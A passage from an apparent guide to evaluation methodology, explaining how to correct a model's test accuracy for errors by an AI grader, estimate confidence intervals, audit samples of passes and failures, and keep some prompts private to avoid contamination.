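Say the people find that 50 of the 250 failures are correct and 7 of the 350 passes are wrong. Let *u* = 0.20 be the first share and *v* = 0.02 the second. These are not yet the grader's error rates, because *u* is a share of the failures, not of the correct answers. The true accuracy and the two rates for the formula are

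*a* = *q*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *q*)*u* = 0.784 + 0.040 = 0.824

*s* = *q*(1 − *v*) / *a* = 0.784 / 0.824 = 0.951

*f* = *qv* / (1 − *a*) = 0.016 / 0.176 = 0.091

The model's accuracy on this test is therefore about 82.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 points either way. The acceptance rate is also fairly precise, at roughly 94% to 96%, but the false-pass rate could be from about 5% to 17% because the estimate is based on only seven wrong answers. A firm figure for false passes would require sampling many more passes.

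An evaluator who can't audit every response set this way may correct the scores with error rates from a separate sample, but the confidence interval should then include the uncertainty in those rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two reviewers made similar points. In a labelled sample, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers randomly redrew both the data and these two rates 10,000 times, corrected the result each time, and used the middle 95% of the corrected results as the interval.

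When a model scores close to 100%, people can read all the failures. Reading the 73 GPT-6.2 Astra answers that were marked wrong would take an afternoon. Checking the passes takes a larger sample. If people check 300 passes and find no mistakes, the share of wrong answers among all the passes could still be as high as 1%. When a test repeats its prompts, the 300 should come from different prompts, since errors on the same prompt tend to recur.

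Publishing the responses lets others re-grade them, but it can also reveal the questions, which developers might then train on. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the other 432 private to prevent this. Evaluators who keep some questions private can still publish the responses to the public ones, along with the audited error rates for the whole test.
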